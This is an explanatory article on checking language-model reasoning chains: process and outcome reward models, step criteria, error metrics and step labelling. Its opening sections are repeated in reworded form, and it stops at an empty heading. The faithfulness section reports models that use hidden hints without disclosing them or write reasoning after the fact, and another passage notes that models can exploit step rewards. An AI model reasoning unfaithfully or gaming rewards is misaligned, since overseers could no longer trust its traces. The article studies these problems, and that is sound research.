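# Verifying the reasoning chains of large language models: process reward models, LLM judges, retrieval checks and formal checkers

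## What it means to check a chain of reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Given a problem, current models usually write out intermediate steps before they state an answer. These steps form a reasoning chain, which researchers also call a trace or a chain of thought. A verifier is any procedure that takes a question and a reasoning chain and returns a verdict or a score. It may be another language model, a few lines of code that compare two numbers, or proof-checking software. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several solutions, to filter training data and to reward a model during training. Verifiers can also help people decide whether to rely on a model's answer.

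*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its network, while hard problems need a number of operations that grows with the size of the problem. Writing down partial results and reading them back lets the model keep working for as long as the problem requires. It also leaves a record that someone can inspect. An answer alone gives them much less to inspect, because the same answer can come from a sound derivation, a memorised fact or a lucky mistake.

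Three short chains, each with a different fault, serve as running examples.

| Chain | Question | Steps | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Simplify 16/64. | A1: There is a 6 above the line and a 6 below it. A2: Cancelling the sixes leaves 1/4. | 1/4 |
| B | Solve x² = 3x. | B1: Divide both sides by x. B2: This gives x = 3. | x = 3 |
| C | In what year did Albert Einstein die? | C1: Einstein was born in 1879. C2: Einstein died aged 86. C3: Hence Einstein died in 1965. | 1965 |

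Chain A reaches the right answer through an invalid step. The same trick would turn 13/36 into 1/6, and those fractions are not equal. Chain B divides by x, which is valid only if x is not zero, so it misses the solution x = 0. Chain C reasons correctly from a false premise about Einstein, who died in 1955, aged 76.

### Cutting a chain into steps

A verifier that judges individual steps needs a rule for where each step ends. Most researchers split the chain at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which proposes having several models evaluate a chain jointly. This rule is easy to apply, and models tend to leave a blank line between steps. But it can split a code snippet, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases. *Reasoning Jury* therefore splits only at blank lines that follow a full stop, a question mark or an exclamation mark.

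*TRACES* (2026) lists other ways to split a chain into steps: cutting at every sentence, prompting the model to emit a special marker between thoughts, or asking a model to segment the text afterwards. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) uses the last method but only lets the model place markers between existing fragments of text, so it cannot rewrite the chain while segmenting it. Step sizes vary widely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that scores every token (the fragment of text a model produces at a time) and others that merge neighbouring steps into larger ones.

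*TRACES* found no consensus in the literature on what a step is. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that splitting a program at every line breaks up code that makes sense only as a whole, while treating each function as one step gives little information about where an error is. A verifier may also reject sound work because it was split at an awkward place. If Chain C were written as one sentence ("Einstein was born in 1879 and died aged 86, so he died in 1965"), a single verdict would cover a true fact, a false fact and a correct sum. Step-level scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both studies split their chains the same way.

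### Outcome checks and process checks

An outcome check examines the final answer only. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a function of the question x and the answer y:

R_out(x, y) = 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

A process check examines the steps that lead to the answer. It gives each step t a score r_t that depends on the question and on everything written up to that step. In the simplest version the scores of all T steps are added:

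R_proc = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

An outcome check that compares each example chain's final answer with a stored correct answer passes Chain A and fails Chains B and C. A process check that works as intended fails all three and locates the errors at steps A2, B1 and C2.

Some outcome checks don't need a stored answer, but Chain B shows what can go wrong without one. Substituting x = 3 into the equation gives 9 = 9, so a substitution check passes the chain. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, reports the same problem in a real run. A system proposed a = 2 for a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2, and substitution passed it but could not have revealed the missing 0. Yin distinguishes correctness, which means that every proposed candidate satisfies the condition, from completeness, which means that no candidate is missing. Substitution can establish correctness but not completeness. A computer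 algebra program can find the full solution set for an equation like this, and comparing the proposed answer with that set reveals any missing solution.

Outcome checks are easy wherever a checkable answer exists, but they give only one bit of information about a whole chain. Process checks give more information, but they take more work. Zheng and colleagues note that the solutions in two common test sets, ProcessBench and PRMBench, average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so labeling steps takes many times as much work as labeling answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that a badly specified step reward is easier for a model in training to exploit.

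Two kinds of trained model are named for this distinction. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step, and an outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to predict whether a whole solution reaches the right answer. Surveys describe the ORM somewhat differently. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, write that outcome verification ignores the intermediate steps, whereas Liu and colleagues define the ORM as a function of the problem and the entire chain. The second description fits the mathematics better. An ORM takes the steps as input and may well give a lower score when they look odd, but its training target is the answer, so that target does not penalise it for giving Chain A a high score.

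Right answers with flawed steps are common on hard problems, and they come about in several ways. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the ones its researchers observed in a small model:

- An error may not matter to the question, as when a chain finds x = −5 instead of 5 and the question asks for |x|.
- The model may apply an operation without checking its preconditions and get away with it. Chain B would belong here if the question had asked only for the largest solution.
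- Numbers may coincide, as in Chain A.
- The correct expression may simply appear after some confused lines, with no derivation. This is the "miracle step" of the title.

An outcome check looks only at the final answer, so it passes a chain that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore treats judging whether an answer is right and finding errors in a process as separate abilities, and recommends that developers of process reward models report a step-level score alongside outcome accuracy.

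### Four criteria for a step

Calling a step "wrong" can mean several things. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the criteria used in earlier work into four categories: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility.

Groundedness means agreeing with the question and any sources supplied with it. In Lee and Hockenmaier's example, a document gives New York as the drummer Buddy Rich's birthplace, but the chain gives Chicago. Whether C2 is grounded depends on what the verifier has been given. If the question about Einstein came with a biography, C2 is ungrounded. If it came alone, someone must first find a source to check C2 against.

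A step is valid if it follows from what came before it and contains no error. Researchers who work on factual questions usually equate validity with entailment, meaning that the earlier steps imply the new one or, in a weaker version, don't contradict it, while those who work on mathematics usually mean that the calculation is correct. These definitions give different results for step A2 of Chain A. A verifier that tests only the equation passes A2, because 16/64 does equal 1/4, but one that tests whether the stated reason justifies the equation fails it.

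A coherent step relies only on what has already been introduced. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step explains the 42. The step can still be valid, because the 42 may be derivable from the question by a step the model left out. Coherence is the least objective of the criteria, because people differ about which steps are too obvious to write down. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the sentence "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of annotators marked as a necessary step and another did not.

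A step has utility if it makes a correct final answer more likely. In the Game of 24, for example, a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. If the numbers are 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful, since 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The step 4 + 5 = 9 is also correct arithmetic, but it is not useful because no combination of 9, 6 and 7 gives 24.

A valid step can lack utility, as 4 + 5 = 9 does, and an invalid step such as A2 can still have it. C3 is valid given C1 and C2, but it is ungrounded if the question came with a source that dates Einstein's death to 1955. A chain can also make an invalid inference from grounded inputs, for example by taking the correct birth year and the correct age of 76 from the question and adding them up to 1965.

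C3 is a good inference from a bad premise, and people who label steps have to decide how to treat such cases. Under the explicit rule in *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set for reasoning about sound recordings, a step that merely restates the current position is correct even if something earlier was false. A step that uses the earlier falsehood to advance the argument or reach a final decision is incorrect, and it inherits the type of the original error. C3 is therefore a factual error by that rule, but correct under a purely local notion of validity. Neither convention is mistaken, but a verifier trained under one will look worse when tested under the other.

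There is some evidence that the criteria also differ in practice. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores of the same verifiers on different criteria. On REVEAL, a test set of commonsense questions, skill at judging groundedness correlated only weakly with skill at judging validity. On PRMBench, scores for validity and coherence correlated closely. Scores for validity and utility correlated, but reward models trained on utility labels were clearly worse at finding invalid steps than models trained from the same base on validity labels. A verifier's good score on one criterion is therefore weak evidence that it judges another well, except perhaps for validity and coherence.

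The criteria also fit chains badly when the model corrects itself. Recent models try a step, write "Wait, this reasoning is not correct" and start again. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that the abandoned step scores low on validity and utility even though the model has repaired it. A verifier that rejects every chain with an invalid step will reject many good chains of this kind.

### A valid chain and the computation behind it

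All four criteria apply only to the text, so they can't establish whether it describes how the model actually reached its answer. Some researchers call that property faithfulness, which is confusing because others use the word for agreement with the sources or with earlier steps.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful chains by how information from the question reaches the answer. In a faithful chain it passes through the written steps, while in an unfaithful one it bypasses them and the steps merely look plausible. A model asked to simplify 16/64 has very probably seen the answer in its training data, so it could settle on 1/4 first and then write "divide both by 16", a valid step that played no part in reaching the answer. Chain A is invalid, but it might still be faithful, since the model may really have cancelled the sixes.

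Reading a chain of reasoning cannot show whether the model computed its answer from the written steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses artificial chains of three expressions, where each should follow from the one before. If a model writes all three correctly, an observer cannot tell whether it worked step by step or explained its answer afterwards. An experimenter can test this by replacing the middle expression and letting the model continue. A model that works stepwise computes the last expression from the replacement, while a model that skips steps computes it from the first expression. For Chain C, one would change "aged 86" to "aged 76". If the model then writes 1955, the written age affected its answer, but if it still writes 1965, it got the year some other way.

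Such tests have given researchers reason for doubt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models used a hint planted in the prompt without mentioning it in their chains, and others in which a model kept writing long after settling on an answer. The same review cites findings that chains tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to succeed. Nwadike and colleagues also report the objection that the hint experiments demand too much. A chain can play a causal role in producing the answer without mentioning every influence on it.

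I think the objection weakens the claim that those experiments prove chains have no effect on the model's answers, but it does not justify inferring that a chain is faithful because it is valid.

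## What it means to check a chain of reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Given a problem, current models usually write out intermediate steps before they state an answer. Researchers call these steps a reasoning chain, a trace or a chain of thought. A verifier is any procedure that takes a question and a reasoning chain and returns a verdict or a score. It may be another language model, a few lines of code that compare two numbers, or proof-checking software. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several solutions, filter training data and reward a model during training. Verifiers can also help people decide whether to rely on a model's answer.

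*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its network, while hard problems need a number of operations that grows with the problem. By writing down partial results and reading them back, the model can keep working for as long as the problem requires. This also leaves a record that somebody can inspect. A bare answer offers much less to inspect, since the same answer can come from a sound derivation, a memorised fact or a lucky mistake.

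Three short chains, each with a different fault, serve as running examples.

| Chain | Question | Steps | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Simplify 16/64. | A1: There is a 6 above the line and a 6 below it. A2: Cancelling the sixes leaves 1/4. | 1/4 |
| B | Solve x² = 3x. | B1: Divide both sides by x. B2: This gives x = 3. | x = 3 |
| C | In what year did Albert Einstein die? | C1: Einstein was born in 1879. C2: Einstein died aged 86. C3: Hence Einstein died in 1965. | 1965 |

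Chain A reaches the right answer through an invalid step. The same step would turn 13/36 into 1/6, which is false. Chain B divides by x, which is valid only if x is not zero, so it misses the solution x = 0. Chain C reasons correctly from a false premise about Einstein, who died in 1955 at the age of 76.

### Cutting a chain into steps

A verifier that judges steps needs a rule for where each step ends. Most researchers split the chain at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which proposes having several models evaluate a chain jointly. This rule is easy to apply, and models tend to leave a blank line between thoughts, but it can split a code snippet, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases. *Reasoning Jury* therefore splits only at blank lines that follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

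*TRACES* (2026) lists ways to divide a chain into steps: cutting at every sentence, prompting the model to emit a special marker between thoughts, or asking a model to segment the text afterwards. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) uses the last method, but the model can only place markers between existing fragments of text, so it cannot rewrite the chain. Step sizes vary widely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that scores every token (tokens are the pieces of text a model generates one at a time) and others that merge neighbouring steps into larger ones.

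*TRACES* found no consensus in the literature on what a step is. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that treating every line of a program as a step breaks up code that makes sense only as a whole, while treating each function as a step lets the verifier locate an error only roughly. A verifier may also reject sound work because it was split at an awkward place. If Chain C, for example, were written as one sentence ("Einstein was born in 1879 and died aged 86, so he died in 1965"), it would receive a single verdict covering a true fact, a false fact and a correct sum. Step-level scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both split their chains the same way.

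### Outcome checks and process checks

An outcome check examines the final answer only. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a function of the question x and the answer y:

R_out(x, y) = 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

A process check examines the steps that lead to the answer. It gives each step t a score r_t that depends on the question and on everything written up to that step. The simplest version adds up the scores of all T steps:

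R_proc = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

An outcome check that compares each example chain's final answer with a stored correct answer passes Chain A and fails Chains B and C. A process check that works as intended fails all three and identifies the faulty step in each (A2, B1 and C2).

An outcome check doesn't always need a stored answer, but Chain B shows that a check without one can miss a lost solution. Substituting x = 3 into the equation gives 9 = 9, so a check by substitution passes the chain. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, reports the same failure in a real run. A system proposed a = 2 for a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2, and substitution passed it without revealing the missing 0. Yin distinguishes correctness, which means that every proposed candidate satisfies the condition, from completeness, which means that no candidate is missing. Substitution can establish correctness but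 not completeness, however carefully one does it. Comparing the proposed answer with the full solution set, which a computer algebra program can work out for an equation like this, reveals the missing solution.

Outcome checks take little work when an answer can be checked, but they give only one bit of information about a whole chain. Process checks give more information but take more work. Zheng and colleagues note that solutions in two common test sets, ProcessBench and PRMBench, average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so labeling steps takes an annotator many times the work of labeling answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that a badly specified step reward is easier for a model to exploit during training.

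Two kinds of trained model are named after this distinction. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step, and an outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to predict whether a whole solution reaches the right answer. Surveys give slightly different descriptions of the ORM. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, write that outcome verification ignores the intermediate steps, whereas Liu and colleagues define the ORM as a function of the problem and the entire chain. An ORM that fits Liu and colleagues' definition takes the steps as input and may well give a lower score when they look odd. But its training target is the answer, so that target does not penalise it for giving Chain A a high score.

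Right answers with flawed steps are common on hard problems, and they come about in several ways. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the cases that turned up in a small model:

- An error may not matter to the question, as when a chain finds x = −5 instead of 5 and the question asks for |x|.
- The model may apply an operation without checking its preconditions and get away with it. Chain B would belong here if the question had asked only for the largest solution.
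- Numbers may coincide, as in Chain A.
- The correct expression may simply appear after some confused lines, with no derivation. This is the "miracle step" of the title.

An outcome check passes all of these. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore treats judging answers and finding errors in a process as separate abilities, and recommends a step-level score alongside outcome accuracy.

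### Four criteria for a step

A reasoning step can be "wrong" in several senses. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the criteria used in earlier work into four categories: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility.

A step is grounded if it agrees with the question and any sources supplied with it. In Lee and Hockenmaier's example of an ungrounded step, a document gives New York as the birthplace of the drummer Buddy Rich, but the chain gives Chicago. C2 is ungrounded if the question about Einstein came with a biography, because the biography would contradict it. When no source is supplied, someone has to find one before checking C2.

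A step is valid if it follows from the earlier steps and contains no error. Researchers who work on factual questions usually take this to mean that the earlier steps entail the new one or, in a weaker version, don't contradict it. Researchers who work on mathematics usually mean that the calculation is correct. These definitions can give different results for the same step. In step A2 of Chain A, the equation 16/64 = 1/4 is true but the stated reason doesn't justify it, so a verifier that tests only the equation passes the step, while one that tests whether the reason justifies the equation fails it.

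A step is coherent if the chain has already introduced everything the step relies on. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step explains the 42. It can still be valid, since the 42 may follow from the question by a step the model left out. Coherence is the least objective of the criteria, because people differ about which steps are too obvious to write down. For example, one group of annotators marked "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step, and another did not (Lee and Hockenmaier).

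A step has utility if it makes a correct final answer more likely. In the Game of 24, for example, a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. If the numbers are 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The step 4 + 5 = 9 is also correct, but it is not useful because no combination of 9, 6 and 7 gives 24.

So a step can be valid but have no utility, like 4 + 5 = 9, or have utility but be invalid, like A2. C3 is valid given C1 and C2, but it is ungrounded if the question came with a source that dates Einstein's death to 1955. If a chain instead takes the correct birth year and age of 76 from the question but adds them up to 1965, its inputs are grounded but its inference is invalid.

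People who label steps also have to decide how to treat a good inference from a bad premise, such as C3. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set for reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step as correct if it merely restates the current position, even if something earlier was false. A step that uses the earlier falsehood to advance the argument or reach a final decision counts as incorrect and inherits the original error's type. C3 is therefore labeled a factual error under this rule, though it would be correct under a purely local notion of validity. Neither convention is mistaken, but a verifier trained under one will look worse when tested under the other.

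There is some evidence that the criteria are also distinct in practice. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores of the same verifiers on different criteria. On REVEAL, a test set of commonsense questions, scores for judging groundedness correlated only weakly with scores for judging validity. On PRMBench, scores for validity and coherence correlated strongly. Results for validity and utility were mixed. Scores on the two correlated, but reward models trained on utility labels were clearly worse at finding invalid steps than models trained from the same base on validity labels. A good score on one criterion is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another, except possibly for validity and coherence.

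The criteria are a poor fit for chains in which the model corrects itself. Recent models try an approach, write "Wait, this reasoning is not correct" and start again. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that the abandoned step scores low on validity and utility even though the model has repaired it. A verifier that rejects a chain for any invalid step will reject many good chains of this kind.

### A valid chain and the computation behind it

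All four criteria concern the text, so a chain can meet them all and still not describe how the model actually reached its answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if it does describe this, but the term is confusing because others use it for agreement with the sources or with earlier steps.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful chains by how information from the question reaches the answer. In a faithful chain it passes through the written steps, while in an unfaithful one it bypasses them, even though they look plausible. Validity and faithfulness can each occur without the other. A model asked to simplify 16/64 has very probably met the answer in its training data, so it could write the valid step "divide both by 16" when 1/4 was already settled. Chain A is invalid, but it might accurately record a model that did cancel the sixes.

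Even when every step in a chain is correct, reading it cannot show whether the model worked step by step or wrote an explanation after the fact. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) tests this with artificial chains of three expressions, where each should follow from the one before. The experimenter replaces the middle expression and lets the model continue. A model that works stepwise computes the last expression from the replacement, while a model that skips steps computes it from the original question. The same test on Chain C would change "aged 86" to "aged 76". If the model still writes 1965, the number came from somewhere other than the written age.

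Tests of faithfulness have given researchers reason to doubt that chains show how a model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models used a hint planted in the prompt without mentioning it in their chains, and others in which a model kept writing long after its answer was fixed. It also cites findings that chains tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to succeed. Nwadike and colleagues also relay the objection that many such tests demand too much, because a chain can help produce the answer without mentioning every influence on it. This is a good argument against dismissing chains as mere decoration, but it doesn't show that a valid chain is faithful. A pass from a verifier is evidence about the written argument, and hence about the answer, but it doesn't establish what the model computed.

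### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

A verifier can accept a flawed step or chain (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). The usual statistical names, false positive and false negative, are ambiguous here because their meaning depends on whether an error counts as the positive case. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) treats an error as the positive case, so its "false negative" is a flawed proof that the judge accepted. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the mistakes verifiers make during training, a "false negative" is a correct answer that the checker rejected. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses "false positive" for a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed steps. A high false negative rate may therefore describe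 a lenient verifier or a strict one, depending on the paper's definitions.

The basic measures are easiest to follow on invented counts. Suppose a verifier judges 100 chains, of which 20 contain a flaw.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chains | 76 | 4 (false rejections) | 80 |
| Flawed chains | 8 (false acceptances) | 12 | 20 |

Accuracy, the share of right verdicts, is 88%, but a verifier that accepts everything would score 80%. Precision and recall are more informative. With flaws as the positive case, precision is the share of rejected chains that are flawed (12 out of 16, or 75%), and recall is the share of flawed chains that the verifier rejects (12 out of 20, or 60%). With sound chains as the positive case, the same table gives a precision of 76 out of 84, about 90%, and a recall of 76 out of 80, or 95%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the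 two recalls, 77.5%. It is the same whichever case counts as positive, and a verifier that accepts everything scores only 50%.

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) faced the accuracy problem in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, with a set of 2,464 yes-or-no criteria for investment-banking work. The work met 66.3% of the criteria, so a verifier that always answers "met" is 66.3% accurate but finds no failures. The paper therefore reports F1 for the unmet criteria, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The always-"met" verifier scores zero on it. In the invented table, F1 for flaws is about 67%.

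Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If only 2 chains in 100 were flawed and the verifier still rejected 60% of flawed chains and 5% of sound ones, about four out of five rejections would be false alarms. Precision measured on a test set with many errors may therefore not hold for a strong model that makes few.

Even the simplest outcome checks tend to err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* collects results for rule-based programs that compare a mathematical answer with a stored one. Counting correct answers as the positive case, their precision is at least 0.99, but their average recall is between 0.86 and 0.93. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected because the checker mishandled language, formatting or notation. A mathematical answer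 that such a program accepts is therefore usually correct, but its rejections are worth rechecking.

### How surveys divide the field

Recent overviews classify these methods by different properties, so they can put the same method in different categories. FOVER trains a process reward model on step labels that formal verification tools produce. Zheng and colleagues organise their survey around a cycle of generating data, training process reward models and using those models, which produces better data. They place FOVER under automated data generation. Venktesh and colleagues classify verifiers by how developers build and train them: heuristic rules, discriminative models that output a score, generative models that write a critique, reasoning models trained for verification, and symbolic methods. They place FOVER under symbolic methods. Both placements are defensible, but the second may mislead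 because Venktesh and colleagues credit symbolic verifiers with formal guarantees, whereas FOVER uses formal tools only to prepare its training data. It checks new chains with a neural network that estimates a score, as any other process reward model does.

Each survey has gaps. Lee and Hockenmaier's division by criterion makes clear what a verdict concerns, but it lists prompted language models under all four criteria and doesn't show the resources a check requires. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their cycle simplifies hybrid methods by listing each under its main aspect, and they give little attention to verifiers that are not process reward models. Venktesh and colleagues cover only test-time scaling, the practice of using extra computation when a model answers, so they give less attention to verifiers that serve mainly as training rewards.

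Liu and colleagues sort reward models by whether they guide a model as it answers, curate training data, or supply rewards in reinforcement learning. This is useful because a reward model that does well in one role may do badly in another. But they exclude work that relies only on rule-based checkers, such as unit tests and answer comparison, so the survey leaves out the most obvious alternative to a learned reward model.

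Yin's single-author proposal sorts checks into levels by where their standard of correctness comes from. At L0, the standard is the judgment of the model under test or a similar one. L1 uses rules derived from the text of the problem, and L2 uses an independent standard such as a known answer or the result of an execution. L3 uses a formal system that can also establish completeness for one property, and L4 uses one that can do so for a whole domain. L5 would require completeness for any property, which is impossible. On this scale, checking Chain B by substitution is L2, and comparing solution sets raises the check to L3.

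The question is a good one, and the other surveys hardly address it. But Yin states that a level does not measure how often a verdict is right, and the placements are less settled than the scale suggests. Yin assessed 11 of the 17 surveyed papers from their abstracts alone. When language models applied the scheme without seeing Yin's answers, they agreed with Yin only moderately (a Cohen's kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.43 to 0.55), and no independent human raters have tried it. Yin also places DiVeRSe, a step verifier, at L2 because its training labels come from known answers, although its verdict on a new chain is a trained model's estimate.

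One can instead group verifiers by what they compute. A process reward model assigns each step a number. An LLM judge is a language model prompted, without special training, to assess a chain in words, while a generative verifier is trained to write out its checking before it gives a verdict. Some methods first split a chain into claims and the premises each claim depends on. Others compare steps with documents, or run code and look at the result. Formal methods translate steps into a logical language so that a solver or a proof assistant (software that checks every inference of a formal proof) can check them. This grouping also has a gap. Two process reward models may have the same architecture and perform the same computation, yet one scores whether a step is correct and the other how likely the chain is to reach a correct answer, because their developers labelled the training steps differently.

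## Where the labels for individual steps come from

A process reward model learns to predict the labels on its training steps, so what its scores measure depends on how those steps were labelled. Developers have taken labels from people, sampled completions, stronger language models and formal tools. In Chain A, step A2 invalidly cancels the sixes in 16/64 but produces the right answer. Some labelling methods mark A2 as an error, while others give it the best label available.

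### Labels from people

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained an early process reward model on human labels for solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. Under the instructions, a step contained a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later steps counted as incorrect.

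This definition mixes validity with utility, so the step 4 + 5 = 9 in the Game of 24, which is true but does not help reach 24, is a major mistake. C3, the correct inference from Einstein's false age, counts as incorrect under the rule about later steps because it comes after C2.

Uesato and colleagues removed about 20% of their data because annotators disagreed too often or had flagged a problem as ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. They also trained an outcome reward model using only labels for whether the final answer was correct. Its predictions matched the human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched the answer labels it was trained on for only 77% of steps. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer, and warn that the result may hold only where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

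Even on grade-school problems, a solution can contain a false step and still reach the correct answer. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model correctly found six masks a day, then wrote "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12.

Six months later, OpenAI researchers released far more labels on harder problems (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The labellers saw the final answer but no reference solution, so they would not favour one route to the answer. In the main phase they stopped at the first negative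 step, so a step like C3 would have no label.

Lightman and colleagues describe "neutral" steps in two ways. In the main text, neutral steps are ambiguous, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is still valid. In the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive step must also make progress towards the solution. For their main results, the researchers counted neutral steps as positive, which brings the positive label closer to validity alone. This choice made little difference to the results.

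Because labelling was expensive, the labellers for PRM800K mostly saw wrong-answer solutions that the current reward model had scored highly, and the model was retrained between rounds. In a smaller experiment, this kind of selection made the labels an estimated 2.6 times or so as data-efficient as labels on randomly chosen solutions. But it also meant that only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end with the right answer, so chains like A, with a right answer and a flawed step, can make up no more than that.

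Lightman and colleagues tested the model by sampling 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and keeping the one it scored highest for each problem. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, and the model beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting. That was a strong result in 2023, but later models score higher without selecting among many samples. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) lists 90.0% for OpenAI's o1-mini on the same test with one attempt per problem.

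The process and outcome reward models had different training data, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large process reward model to label identical data for training smaller models. Step labels again gave better results than outcome labels, whether the outcome labels came from checking final answers or from the large model's labels for whole solutions. This is better evidence for the value of step labels, although a model replaced the human labellers.

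### Labels from sampled completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. To label a step, they give a language model the question and the chain up to and including that step. This model, the completer, writes N continuations, each ending in a final answer. Each continuation is a rollout. If a₁, …, a_N are the answers and a* is the reference answer, the step can get either of two labels:

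soft label = (number of answers a_j equal to a*) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one a_j equals a*, and 0 otherwise.

If three of eight rollouts reach the reference answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

Math-Shepherd labels steps only by sampling continuations and comparing final answers. The survey by Zheng and colleagues mistakenly describes it as a pipeline that validates steps with symbolic tools and consistency heuristics. The difference matters because a symbolic check of a calculation would test validity, whereas sampled continuations measure utility. Wang and colleagues explicitly define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

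In chain A, for example, the result, 1/4, is already in A2, so a completer only has to repeat it. All eight rollouts would normally match the reference answer, giving the invalid step soft and hard labels of 1. Chain C is less predictable. If every rollout uses the age of 86, they all end with 1965 and C2 gets a label of 0. But a completer may also draw on its training data and write 1955, the year Einstein died, and a single such rollout makes the hard label 1.

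The opposite error, labeling a valid step as wrong, can occur in difficult problems. One of Lightman and colleagues' examples asks for a simpler form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. Their generator solved it in 0.1% of attempts. Rewriting the tangent as sine over cosine is a valid first step, but it leaves most of the work to do. If a completer's chance of success after that step is also 0.1%, the step will get a label of 0 about 99% of the time, because all eight rollouts will fail.

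More rollouts reduce this error but make the other one worse. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, the hard label is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each rollout from a step independently has a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. You can't tell from rollouts alone whether the success rate is low because the step is wrong and the model completing the solution occasionally recovers, or because the step is right and the rest of the problem is hard.

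Wang and colleagues saw part of this effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from four rollouts matched the human labels on 86% of steps. Adding rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, probably because more flawed steps passed, but it brought soft labels closer to the human labels. The 86% may be too high an estimate for new problems, since that completer had trained on a dataset derived from the GSM8K training questions. Labels were markedly worse when the completer had not seen the questions being labelled.

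One way to allow for a problem's difficulty is to compare the success rate after a step with the rate before it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) does this for models that write software tests. A valid step that leaves a 10% success rate unchanged can then get a good label. The method can't make this comparison for the first step or after a prefix from which no rollout succeeded, so in those cases it requires a success rate of at least 50%. The opening step of the tangent problem would therefore still fail. The researchers inspected 450 of the resulting labels by hand and corrected 46.

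### Searching for the first error

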